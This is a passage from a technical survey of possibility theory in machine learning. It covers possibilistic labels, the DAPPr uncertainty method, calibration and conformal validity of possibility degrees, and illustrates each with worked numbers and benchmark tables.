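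Other work uses the harder version of the task. The experiments in *DPNL* gave the systems only the sums, and DeepProbLog did not finish once the numbers had three or more digits. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) compares several ways of evaluating logical rules within a network. Probabilistic calculation and a fuzzy logic that multiplies degrees of truth were the most accurate on addition.

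### Uncertain rules and the quality of the degrees

The rules of arithmetic and Sudoku have no exceptions, so r = s = 0 is correct throughout. The experiments therefore don't test the ability to represent exceptions, which distinguishes possibilistic rules from ordinary ones. Baaj and Marquis state that they have not tried their learning method on rules that aren't equivalences or on graded targets. A suitable test would need rules like the one about pets and collars, with known exceptions in the data. In such a test, the learned parameters could be wrong, and the choice of conversion could affect the answers.

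The experiments also don't test the output degrees. The score depends only on which answer has the highest possibility, so a certainty of 0.999 counts the same as one of 0.001. This matters most for long sums, because the sum of two 100-digit numbers depends on 200 images and the minimum rule doesn't add up small doubts about each one.

Some newer papers measure more than accuracy. *Casper* also reports how often the predicted digits add up to the predicted sum. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* uses single-digit addition to study conformal sets, sets of answers designed to contain the correct one with a chosen frequency. A comparable test of Π-NeSy would group its answers by the certainty it assigns them and count the errors in each group.

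## Training neural networks with possibility distributions

Possibility theory can contribute more when it is used in training than when it is only used to convert a softmax output into possibility degrees, which adds no information. One option is to use possibility distributions as labels for data whose correct class is uncertain. Another is to train a network to output a possibility distribution over the class probabilities, so that it can make the same prediction with more or less confidence.

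### Labels that exclude classes by degrees

An annotator may think that a blurred photograph shows a cat without being able to exclude a dog or a fox. The possibility distribution (1, 0.7, 0.3) can express this. But a softmax classifier outputs probabilities, so training requires a rule for deciding which outputs agree with the label. Baaj and Marquis accept every probability vector that satisfies two kinds of constraints. If we number the n classes from most to least possible, the constraints for each r from 1 to n − 1 are

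dominance: p_1 + … + p_r ≥ 1 − π_{r+1}

order: lower limit ≤ p_r − p_{r+1} ≤ upper limit

These n − 1 dominance constraints guarantee dominance for every event. The lower limit on the difference is positive if π_r is greater than π_{r+1}, and both limits are 0 if the two degrees are equal. The upper limits can keep the top probability from becoming too large.

For the label (1, 0.51, 0.50), dominance requires p_1 ≥ 0.49 and p_1 + p_2 ≥ 0.50. The vector (0.49, 0.50, 0.01) satisfies both, although its most probable class is only the second most possible. The order constraints exclude this vector because, in the paper's example, they require p_1 − p_2 to lie between 0.001 and 0.49, and p_2 − p_3 between 0.001 and 0.005.

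To calculate the loss, the program finds the accepted vector p* that is closest to the network's output q. It measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(p, q) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k)

The loss is D(p*, q), which is 0 if the output already satisfies the constraints. For q = (0.48, 0.261, 0.259), only the constraint p_1 ≥ 0.49 fails. The projection raises the first probability to 0.49 and reduces the other two in proportion, so p* is about (0.49, 0.256, 0.254) and the loss is about 0.0002. The program then adjusts the network to bring its output closer to p* and computes a new projection at the next step.

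A simpler method would convert the label into a single probability vector and train the network towards it. The pignistic transformation turns (1, 0.51, 0.50) into roughly (0.66, 0.17, 0.17). For the same output q, the loss would be about 0.067. Training would keep raising the first probability towards 0.66, although the label is equally compatible with 0.49.

Several constraints may fail at once, and correcting one can violate another. Each of the 3(n − 1) constraints has an explicit projection formula, but simply applying these formulas in turn doesn't generally give the closest accepted vector. Dykstra's algorithm solves this by storing the correction it made for each constraint and undoing it before projecting onto that constraint again. With 100 classes, it took an average of 144 cycles and 0.05 seconds to satisfy all constraints to within 0.0001, and about 3,000 cycles and one second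 for a tolerance of 10⁻⁸. Training repeats this for every example in a batch, so each step with 128 examples would take about 6 seconds at the looser tolerance if they were processed one after another. The learning experiments used at most 20 classes.

### Results with artificial and human labels

For the first learning experiment, Baaj and Marquis generated 20 classes, each with a random central point in 30, 80 or 150 dimensions. Each example was the central point of its class plus noise. The label gave the true class a degree of 1 and the nearest other class a degree of around 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 0.95. The degrees of the remaining classes fell by 0.01 at a time in order of distance. They trained one linear softmax classifier by projection and another with the pignistic transformation of each label as its target.

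Projection gave higher test accuracy in 35 of 36 settings, and the exception was almost a tie (92.8% against 92.9%). The advantage was largest with 150 dimensions and 200 training examples:

| Degree of the nearest wrong class | Projection | Fixed target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 79.3% | 67.6% |
| 0.6 | 84.1% | 65.2% |
| 0.8 | 85.5% | 60.4% |
| 0.95 | 87.0% | 53.4% |

The fixed target probably does badly in the last row because it is nearly flat. It gives the true class a probability of about 0.11 and the next class 0.06, and the classifier has to reproduce these small differences. Projection only requires a probability of at least 0.05 for the true class and the correct order for the others.

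However, these labels were unusually helpful. The true class always had the highest degree, so no label was wrong, and the ranking of the other 19 classes came from the real central points. The experiment also omits an obvious baseline, ordinary training on the class with degree 1.

The second experiment used ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that many people have labelled according to whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To get possibility degrees for each pair, Baaj and Marquis divided each label's votes by the highest number of votes any label received. They trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model, RoBERTa. Besides the pignistic target, they included a baseline trained directly to match the vote proportions.

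They trained, selected and tested the classifiers in 27 combinations, using all sentence pairs, only ambiguous pairs or only easy pairs at each stage. Projection was best in 15 combinations and tied in one. But when all three stages used all the pairs, accuracy was 50.0% for projection, 49.6% for the pignistic target and 50.5% for the vote proportions. Projection had its clearest advantage when training and selection used only ambiguous pairs. It then scored 46.8% on the full test set, compared with 42.1% for the pignistic target and 43.2% for the vote proportions. Someone who has all the data would have no reason to train that way, since all three methods do better with the full training set. The test set has 314 pairs, 79 of them ambiguous, so many of the differences amount to a few pairs.

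Dividing by the maximum is also a questionable way to obtain these labels, because it can violate dominance. For example, if the votes split 60, 20 and 20, the constraints exclude the actual proportions. The antipignistic transformation would have avoided this. Vote counts are also already frequencies, so they don't need a representation of ignorance. Baaj and Marquis suggest a better test for future work, using face photographs whose annotators could answer "unknown" instead of naming an emotion.

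### From plausible parameters to plausible predictions

A classifier trained on possibilistic labels still outputs a single probability vector, which doesn't indicate how much evidence supports it. *Decoupling epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties with possibility theory* (Hieu, Houssineau and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping probability for randomness in the data and using possibility for lack of knowledge about the model's parameters. In a neural network, these parameters are the weights, θ. For each θ, the network maps an image to class probabilities, which describe the aleatoric uncertainty. A possibility distribution over θ describes the epistemic uncertainty.

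Ni and colleagues apply this idea in a method called DAPPr, short for "Dirichlet-approximated possibilistic posterior predictions". They start with every θ fully possible and then grade each one by its total loss L(θ) on the training data:

π(θ | data) = exp(−L(θ)) / (the highest value of exp(−L) for any parameters)

If the lowest achievable loss is 100, parameters with a loss of 101 have a possibility of exp(−1), or about 0.37, and parameters with a loss of 105 have about 0.007. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, which is the sum of −log of the probability the network gives to each correct label. With this loss, π(θ | data) is the relative likelihood that Löhr and colleagues use.

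Löhr and colleagues use relative likelihood to build credal sets. They choose a threshold, keep the models whose relative likelihood reaches it, and collect these models' predictions. In their example with six successes in ten draws, a threshold of 0.5 keeps every success probability from about 0.41 to 0.77. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) notes that the sets are nested, ranging from all probability vectors as the threshold approaches 0 to only the best-fitting prediction at 1. For neural networks, the method needs an ensemble of trained models, and *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) develops a way to find the plausible range for each class with less computation.

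DAPPr works with all thresholds at once. For a given image, the possibility of a probability vector p is the highest possibility of any θ with which the network outputs p. Suppose one θ has possibility 1 and predicts (0.9, 0.1), while two others have possibilities 0.37 and 0.2 and both predict (0.5, 0.5). Then (0.9, 0.1) has possibility 1 and (0.5, 0.5) has possibility 0.37. Adding a thousand more θ that predict (0.5, 0.5) would not change these values if each had a possibility below 0.37. A Bayesian would instead add up their probabilities, or integrate if θ is continuous, so many poor models could together have considerable weight.

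### The Dirichlet possibility function

The exact possibility distribution over probability vectors can have any shape, so Ni and colleagues approximate it with a formula. For K classes, the network outputs K positive numbers α_1 to α_K with the sum α_0, and the possibility of the vector p is

g(p) = α_0^α_0 × Π_k (p_k / α_k)^α_k

Here Π_k means the product over all classes. The maximum is 1, at p_k = α_k / α_0. The formula has the same form as the relative likelihood of p after observing each class k α_k times. With α = (6, 4), it reproduces the grades for the ten draws, including about 0.82 for (0.5, 0.5).

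The parameters (3, 1) and (30, 10) both make (0.75, 0.25) the most possible prediction, but they differ in how strongly they exclude others. For (0.5, 0.5), the first gives

4⁴ × (0.5/3)³ × (0.5/1)¹ ≈ 0.59

and the second gives the tenth power of this number, or about 0.005. Ni and colleagues measure aleatoric uncertainty by 1 minus the highest probability in the most possible prediction, which is 0.25 in both cases. They measure epistemic uncertainty by K/α_0, which falls from 2/4 = 0.5 to 2/40 = 0.05.

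If every α_k were 0, all predictions would have possibility 1, which is total ignorance. DAPPr can't produce this output because its training formula requires every α_k to be above 1. With ten classes, its least confident output has every α_k close to 1, and the most possible prediction gives each class a probability of 0.1. A confident prediction, with 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others, then has a possibility of only about 10⁻⁸. The least confident output therefore practically excludes confident predictions, although it corresponds to having seen each class only once. The total α_0 may still rank images usefully by how familiar they are, but we can't take the possibility degrees literally.

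### How DAPPr learns its confidence

No data set contains correct values for epistemic uncertainty, so the network needs another reference to learn from. The ideal reference would be the exact possibility distribution g* for each image, but Ni and colleagues accept that finding the best θ for every possible prediction is as impractical as computing the Bayesian integral.

They therefore assume that the network has a high capacity, meaning that it can output any probability vector for one training image without fitting the other images worse. The other images then make no difference to g*, and only the loss on the image itself remains. With cross-entropy, the result is very simple:

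g*(p) = p_y, where y is the labelled class

If a photograph has the label "cat", the prediction (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has possibility 0.6.

To test the assumption, Ni and colleagues retrained a network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, while forcing it to fit a random label for a single image. The total loss on the other images changed by about 0.25. Possibility depends on differences in loss, not ratios, so this change multiplies a possibility by exp(−0.25), or about 0.78. The assumption is therefore a reasonable approximation for single training images, though less accurate than Ni and colleagues suggest when they call the change negligible compared with a total loss of 320.

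A more serious problem is that p_y does not depend on how many similar photographs are in the training data. And if the network could output anything for a new image without fitting the training data worse, every prediction for that image would be fully possible, even if it showed an ordinary cat. The simplified reference therefore can't explain why DAPPr is more confident about familiar images than about unfamiliar ones. That difference must come from how the network generalises from its training images.

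During training, the program finds the vector where the learned g exceeds the reference by the largest factor. This vector has a closed form, obtained by subtracting 1 from the α of the labelled class and dividing all the α values by α_0 − 1. If the network outputs α = (3, 1.5, 1.5) for an image labelled "cat", its most possible prediction is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and the ratio of g to the reference is largest at (2, 1.5, 1.5)/5 = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). At this point, g is about 0.88 and the reference is 0.4. The program lowers g there by raising the α for cat and lowering the other two.

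This procedure penalises the network for excluding too little but not for excluding too much, since any g that stays below the reference is acceptable. Ni and colleagues note that it can make g arbitrarily sharp. To counter this, they add a penalty to the loss:

loss = log g(p̃) + λ × (sum of α_k² over all classes except the labelled one)

Here p̃ is the vector with the largest excess, and λ is a small constant, usually between 0.0002 and 0.005. Because the penalty leaves out the labelled class, it limits that class's α only indirectly, when similar images have other labels. For images whose labels all agree, neither term sets an upper limit on α, and its final value depends on the network and on when training stops.

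Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif show that possibility distributions derived from a loss generally have a similar problem. One can multiply the loss by any positive constant w, which raises every possibility degree to the power w. For example, the parameters (30, 10) give the same degrees as (3, 1) with w = 10. The data can't determine w, because fitting it always gives the smallest value allowed. In their words, "one cannot learn how well one knows something". The value of w is fixed only if the loss comes from a genuine probability model of the data.

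### Ensembles and evidential networks

An ensemble is the most common practical substitute for the Bayesian integral. Researchers train perhaps ten networks from different random starting points and average their predictions. Epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual ones. If five networks assign probability 1 to cat and five assign it to dog, the average is (0.5, 0.5) but each network's prediction has zero entropy, so all the uncertainty is epistemic. If all ten predict (0.5, 0.5), the epistemic uncertainty is zero. Unlike DAPPr, an ensemble compares different models that fit the data, but it takes about ten times as much computation.

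Ni and colleagues also object to the Bayesian approach in principle, using the familiar argument about ignorance. That argument supports the exact possibilistic posterior, but it is weaker for DAPPr because DAPPr replaces that posterior with p_y and its output can't represent total ignorance.

Evidential deep learning, which Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced in 2018, needs only one network. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) describe the method in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class k and adds 1 to get α_k. The α_k values define a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities, and the number of classes, K, divided by the sum of these values measures the lack of confidence. DAPPr uses the same expression for epistemic uncertainty. It also obtains each α_k by adding 1 to a non-negative output, computed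 with the softplus function, log(1 + exp(x)), which is a common choice in evidential learning. When an evidential network also uses softplus, the two methods differ only in how they train the network.

### Benchmarks and the role of the penalty

Ni and colleagues tested whether the methods' epistemic uncertainty could be used to recognise images from outside the training data. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 for perfect separation. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and on CIFAR-100. They tested both sets of networks on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and on a dataset more similar to the training images. The more similar dataset was CIFAR-100 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and TinyImageNet for networks trained on CIFAR-100. F-EDL is a recent variant of evidential learning.

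| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | SVHN | Similar images | CIFAR-100 accuracy | SVHN | Similar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential learning | 83.6 | 79.1 | 84.2 | 45.9 | 56.2 | 70.1 |
| F-EDL | 91.2 | 91.2 | 88.4 | 69.4 | 75.4 | 80.6 |
| DAPPr | 92.0 | 91.7 | 89.4 | 70.9 | 73.3 | 79.1 |
| Ensemble | 93.8 | 86.9 | 89.9 | 75.5 | 75.1 | 80.0 |
| Ensemble of DAPPr networks | 93.6 | 94.7 | 91.5 | 74.4 | 74.3 | 80.9 |

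DAPPr is clearly better than the original evidential method, but its lead over F-EDL is small on CIFAR-10, and F-EDL detects out-of-distribution images better on CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles are more accurate on both data sets.

The results are better on some harder tasks. On photographs of 200 bird species, a single DAPPr network was 56.0% accurate, against 52.6% for an ensemble of ten ordinary networks and 47.2% for a single one. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which the rarest class has a hundredth as many images as the most common one, it reached 68.8%, against 63.7% for the best evidential variant. When Ni and colleagues adapted the language model Mistral-7B to a set of science questions, DAPPr recognised questions from three other collections better than any of the evidential methods they tested. DAPPr adds little training time. On photographs of dog breeds, each pass through the data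 took 37 seconds, compared with 36 seconds for cross-entropy.

The penalty contributes much of this improvement. The table gives the average score for detecting foreign images on two of the data sets. The cross-entropy values are averages of the paper's separate results, which use the entropy of the softmax output as the measure of uncertainty.

| Training loss | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 62.4 | 80.9 |
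| DAPPr without the penalty | 53.7 | 73.0 |
| DAPPr with the penalty from evidential learning | 61.5 | 75.4 |
| DAPPr | 72.2 | 85.5 |

Without its penalty, DAPPr does worse than an ordinary classifier, so the part of the loss that comes from the possibilistic posterior does not by itself produce useful epistemic uncertainty on these data. Ni and colleagues justify the penalty with the principle that one shouldn't commit to more than the evidence supports, but they do not derive its formula from the posterior.

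They consider the penalty specific to their framework because adding it to evidential learning reduced accuracy to 0.8% on the birds and 1.5% on the dogs. But on the very unequal version of CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to evidential learning raised its accuracy from 42.6% to 56.1%.

### Which criticisms of evidential learning also apply to DAPPr?

Ni and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman for the objection that nothing rigorously connects the evidence in evidential learning with epistemic uncertainty. Evidential learning trains the network to fit the labels, then uses the sum of the α_k as a measure of confidence. DAPPr partly answers this objection, because the exact possibilistic posterior defines what the network should learn. But the connection weakens once p_y replaces the posterior, and the size of α_0 then depends on the penalty and the length of training.

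A second complaint is that evidential networks can become less confident when trained on more data. Ni and colleagues trained networks with both methods on different-sized subsets of CIFAR-100. DAPPr's epistemic uncertainty fell steadily with more data, while evidential learning's sometimes rose. This is good evidence that DAPPr behaves more sensibly in practice, although the simplified reference doesn't explain why.

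Pandey and colleagues identify a different problem, in training. When an evidential network has almost no evidence for any class, the gradient of its loss is close to 0, so it hardly learns from that example. They report that one version reached only about 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, almost 40 percentage points below a standard softmax classifier. This happens because the function that keeps the evidence from being negative flattens near zero evidence. DAPPr uses softplus, so its gradient also approaches 0 there, but more slowly, because the first part of its loss becomes very steep as the α of the labelled class approaches 1. DAPPr's accuracy of 70.9% on CIFAR-100 suggests the problem is not severe.

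Methods that aim to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty often fail to do so, and this is the most important criticism of them. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that estimates of the two are often strongly correlated, and attributes this to computing both from the same predicted probabilities. DAPPr computes both from the same α_k, and its penalty pushes the α_k of the wrong classes towards 1. If these all equal 1, the aleatoric measure is (K − 1)/α_0 and the epistemic measure is K/α_0, so the two always rank images identically. For example, with ten classes and α = (91, 1, …, 1), the measures are 0.09 and 0.10.

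The two measures differ only when a second class also has a high α. With α = (46, 46, 1, …, 1), the epistemic measure is again 0.10, but the aleatoric one is 0.54. DAPPr can therefore represent an image that is familiar but ambiguous. It can't represent high epistemic uncertainty together with low aleatoric uncertainty, because no class can dominate when α_0 is small. Ni and colleagues don't report the correlation between the two measures. In one test, they use the aleatoric measure to recognise artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, although such images differ from the training data and should raise epistemic uncertainty.

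## Calibration and reliability of possibility degrees from classifiers

Ni and colleagues tested DAPPr on benchmarks that mainly measure whether a network is less certain about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones. A network can get this order right even if its numbers are far too high or too low. If a system reports with certainty 0.9 that an animal is a cat, its users need to know how often such reports are wrong. Calibration is the usual standard for probabilities, but possibility degrees need a different one because they are bounds.

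### Calibration and its measures

A classifier is calibrated if the events to which it gives probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. For a yes-or-no question, *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

where f(X) is the classifier's output for the input X, and Y is 1 if the correct answer is yes. A calibrated classifier can still be useless. If half of all photographs show a cat, one that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated.

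A reliability diagram plots the stated probabilities against the observed frequencies, so a calibrated classifier lies on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It sorts the n predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.99 on 60 photographs and gets 54 right, and a confidence of 0.70 on another 40 and gets 28 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.09 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.054.

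Errors within a bin can cancel, for example if the network is overconfident about cats and equally underconfident about dogs. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore adds the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, also report the negative log-likelihood, the average cross-entropy loss. Both scores measure how informative the predictions are as well as how well calibrated they are. The classifier that always outputs 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, whereas a calibrated one that outputs either 0.9 or 0.1 has a score of 0.09.

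With more than two classes, calibration can be defined in several ways. Confidence calibration concerns only the top class, and class-wise calibration concerns each class's probability separately. Full calibration requires, for example, that among all images with the output (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), 60% show a cat, 30% a dog and 10% a fox. *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that full calibration implies the other two but doesn't follow from them, and that it is hard to verify empirically.

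### Validity

Possibility degrees call for a one-sided standard. A method is valid if the true outcome Y rarely has a low degree:

P(π(Y) ≤ α) ≤ α for every α between 0 and 1

The true class may therefore have a degree of 0.1 or less in at most 10% of cases. Degrees that are too high never violate the condition.

Users may also ask about events such as "dog or fox". Cella and Martin (2020), in *Strong validity, consonance, and conformal prediction*, call a method strongly valid if, for every event A,

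P(Π(A) ≤ α and Y is in A) ≤ α

For a possibility measure, this follows from the first condition. If Y is in A, then π(Y) is at most Π(A), the highest degree in A, so π(Y) is at most α whenever Π(A) is. Applying this result to the complement of A also limits false certainty, since A has a necessity of at least 1 − α but is false in at most a fraction α of all cases.

The argument holds even for an event chosen after the result is known. It fails for probabilities, even correct ones. In a lottery with 100 equally likely tickets, the winning ticket always had a probability of 0.01, so every draw produces an improbable event that someone can pick out afterwards. Under a valid possibility distribution, the winning ticket can have a degree of 0.01 or less in at most 1% of draws.

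### How conversion passes on the network's errors

The formulas that convert softmax probabilities into possibility degrees contain no information about how often the network is right. Suppose a network gives its top class a probability of 0.99 but is right only 90% of the time. Under the most specific transformation, the top class has necessity 0.99 and every other class has a degree of at most 0.01. The true class is one of these others in 10% of cases, so it has a degree of 0.01 or less ten times as often as validity permits. The antipignistic transformation hardly helps, because it still gives the top class a necessity of at least 0.98.

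If the network is fully calibrated, direct conversion is valid. Under the most specific transformation, the classes with degrees of at most α are the least probable ones, and their total probability is at most α. With full calibration, the true class is therefore among them with a frequency of at most α. Antipignistic degrees are at least as high, so they are valid too. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) makes the equivalent point about sets of the most probable classes, but adds that full calibration is often too strong a condition to hold in practice.

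Calibrated confidence does not guarantee that the possibility degree of every class is reliable. For example, a network might always output (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) when its first class is correct in 60% of cases, its second in 10% and its third in 30%. Its confidence is calibrated, and the necessity of 0.6 for the top class is accurate, but the third class has a possibility of 0.1, which is below its actual frequency of 0.3.

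### Recent evidence on miscalibration

Until recently, studies typically found that networks were overconfident, as Guo and colleagues reported for image networks in 2017. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found underconfidence in newer image models. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the ConvNeXt network was 86.2% accurate but had an ECE of 0.094 because its confidence was too low. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had an ECE of 0.038. Underconfidence is the less harmful error for possibility degrees because it tends to make them too high, which leaves them less informative but still valid.

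Overconfidence has not disappeared, however. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models that decide whether content is harmful, and found every general-purpose model substantially overconfident.

The most common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by a number T before applying the softmax function:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

One chooses T using labelled data held out from training. A value above 1 lowers the confidence. The best values in *Safety-Flag* ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. With two possible answers, a probability of 0.99 would fall to about 0.85 at T = 2.7 and 0.62 at T = 9.0. Scaling with the best values reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. For ConvNeXt, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.094 to 0.016.

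Recalibration can change the possibility degrees considerably. For the photograph with the output (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a temperature of 2 gives about (0.47, 0.33, 0.19). The most specific degrees change from (1, 0.4, 0.1) to (1, 0.53, 0.19), and the antipignistic ones from (1, 0.7, 0.3) to (1, 0.86, 0.58). If one converts by dividing by the largest probability, temperature scaling raises each degree to the power 1/T. This is Klir's formula with the exponent 1/T, so fitting T on held-out data is another way to choose his exponent.

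Baaj and Marquis convert the softmax output to possibility degrees without recalibrating it first. Recalibration should not have changed their accuracy on digit addition or Sudoku, because those answers depended only on the most probable digit in each image. According to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), preserving accuracy is a defining characteristic of temperature scaling. But recalibration would have changed the certainty of the answers. *Hybrid Classification and Reasoning for Image-based Constraint Solving* (2020) examines how recalibration affects a system that classifies several images jointly.

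When rules compare degrees from different images, recalibration can also change which image determines the result. Suppose a classifier with nine classes gives one image 0.55 for one class, 0.45 for another and almost nothing for the rest, and gives a second image 0.60 for one class and 0.05 for each of the other eight. Under the most specific transformation, the top class is more certain for the second image (0.60 against 0.55). With a temperature of 2, it is less certain for the second image (0.30 against 0.53). Recalibration also helps when the images are classified by different networks, because taking the minimum of two networks' degrees assumes that their confidences are comparable. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports that calibration makes the confidences of different models comparable.

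Recalibration may stop working when the data change. Hekler and colleagues applied increasingly severe distortions to ImageNet photographs. At the two highest levels, temperature scaling increased the expected calibration error (ECE) of the EVA model by 0.018 and 0.034.

Kalampalikis and colleagues avoid a separate recalibration step by training the calibrating part together with the rest of the network, but at a lower learning rate. In the simplest version, that part is the network's own final layer, so the method needs no additional parameters or separate data. It generally matched or outperformed the usual methods on three image collections. Such a network is a better starting point for conversion to possibility degrees, but it is not guaranteed to be fully calibrated.

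### Valid degrees from held-out data

Conformal prediction achieves validity without requiring calibrated probabilities. It needs a trained network, some labelled images that played no part in the training, and a score for how badly a class fits an image. A simple score is 1 minus the network's probability for that class. The method first computes the score of the correct class for each of the n held-out images. For a new image, it then gives each class y the degree

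π(y) = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the score of y) / (n + 1)

Suppose the nine held-out scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90, and the network outputs (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) for a new photograph.

| Class | Probability | Score | Held-out scores at least as high | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.35, 0.60, 0.90 | 4/10 = 0.4 |
| dog | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 2/10 = 0.2 |
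| fox | 0.05 | 0.95 | none | 1/10 = 0.1 |

These degrees are valid if all ten photographs come from the same source in random order, because the score of the new photograph's true class is then equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores. The true class has a degree of 0.2 or less only if its score is one of the two highest, which has probability at most 0.2. The same argument works for every other level, and ties can only make the degrees higher.

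The highest degree is 0.4, so the distribution is not normalised. Raising the top degree to 1 gives (1, 0.2, 0.1). This preserves validity because it lowers no degree. Dividing all degrees by 0.4 would also preserve validity, but the result, (1, 0.5, 0.25), is less specific.

Normalising removes the warning given by the original 0.4, which indicates that the network fits even its best class to this photograph less well than it fitted the correct class to six of the nine held-out photographs. Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, suggest reporting this number separately. *A Category-Theoretic Analysis of Conformal Prediction* (2025) likewise treats normalisation as a separate step, since it can change which classes exceed a given level. At α = 0.5, no class exceeds the level before normalisation, but the cat class does afterwards.

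Direct conversion with the most specific transformation gives (1, 0.30, 0.05). The conformal degree is lower for the dog and higher for the fox. No conformal degree can be below 1/(n + 1), here 0.1, because nine examples are too few to show that an error happens less than once in ten cases. The direct degree of 0.05 comes entirely from the network's probability. The conformal degrees also don't dominate the softmax output, since the dog has a probability of 0.25 but a possibility of only 0.2. The conformal bounds come from the network's record on other images, which can justify tighter limits than its stated probabilities.

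Conformal prediction is older than Cella and Martin's work, and researchers mostly use it to produce sets of classes that contain the correct one with a chosen frequency. Cella and Martin's contribution was to treat its output as a possibility distribution, which extends the guarantee from those sets to all events. They also show that an ordinary predictive probability distribution can be unreliable. In their simulations with data from a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, 90% prediction intervals from a flexible Bayesian model contained the next value 73% of the time with 20 observations and 85% with 40. They suspect that no probability distribution can be strongly valid without knowledge of the true distribution, but say they haven't proved it.

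*Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026) adds an argument for using possibility measures rather than more general bounds. If another method satisfies a sufficiently strong form of validity, some possibility measure also satisfies it and is at least as informative. This partly answers the objection that credal sets can express more, but only for someone who requires that form of validity and has no prior information.

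### What the guarantee does not cover

The guarantee holds only on average over cases. Suppose a tenth of a camera's photographs are taken at night, and the true class has a degree of 0.1 or less in all of them but in none of the daytime photographs. The overall rate is exactly 10%, which satisfies the condition at α = 0.1, although the degrees are unreliable at night. Validity is therefore weaker than requiring the degrees to dominate the correct class probabilities for each photograph.

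This guarantee is also an average over the possible held-out samples. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) distinguishes it from a guarantee that holds, with a stated level of confidence, for the sample used. With nine held-out images and no ties, the true class has a degree of 0.1 in 10% of cases on average, but the rate is above 20% for about 13% of samples. With 999 images, the true class has a degree of 0.1 or less in roughly 8% to 12% of cases for 95% of samples.

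Finally, the held-out and new images must be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally probable. Moving the camera from a garden to a forest breaks this assumption. Using training images as held-out data also breaks it, because a network usually assigns higher confidence to its outputs for images it was trained on.

Duplicates can have the same effect without anyone noticing. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI*, found that 36% of the test images in a public collection of brain scans had a near-duplicate in the training data. Six networks had accuracies of 94.5% to 95.6% on the full test set, but 90.3% to 91.7% on images without duplicates or shared patients. On scans from another source, their accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 95.0%. Conformal degrees based on such a test set would probably be too low for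 new patients.

Conformal degrees don't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty either. Chau and colleagues interpret them as measuring total uncertainty, which includes random variation in the labels, errors in the model and the limited number of held-out examples. Even with a perfect model and unlimited data, a second class can keep a high degree if the correct label is partly random.

### Caution against information

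A method that always outputs (1, 1, 1) is valid and useless, as Cella and Martin acknowledge. A report on validity therefore needs a measure of how much the degrees exclude. One option is fuzziness, the sum of all degrees except the highest. Another is nonspecificity, which for degrees sorted from highest to lowest is

Σ_j (π_j − π_{j+1}) log₂ j, where π_{n+1} = 0 for n classes

For the output (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), the methods compare as follows:

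| Method | Degrees | Fuzziness | Nonspecificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, normalised | 1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Most specific | 1, 0.30, 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Antipignistic | 1, 0.55, 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Total ignorance | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1.58 |

The conformal result is the most informative here, but only because the network did well on the held-out images. A worse network would have higher held-out scores and therefore higher degrees for new images, which would be less informative but still valid. The choice of score likewise affects only how informative the degrees are. If the score is the same for every class and image, all degrees are 1.

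### Decisions that need a single probability

For decisions based on expected cost, a calibrated probability is usually more useful than a pair of bounds. Suppose a fox in the garden costs 20 if the henhouse is open, and closing the henhouse costs 1. Closing it is worthwhile if the probability of a fox is above 0.05. With a possibility of 0.1 and a necessity of 0, the expected cost of leaving it open is between 0 and 2, so the bounds don't determine whether to close it. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) call this indecision in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*. The maximality rule led to the same result for the cat flap.

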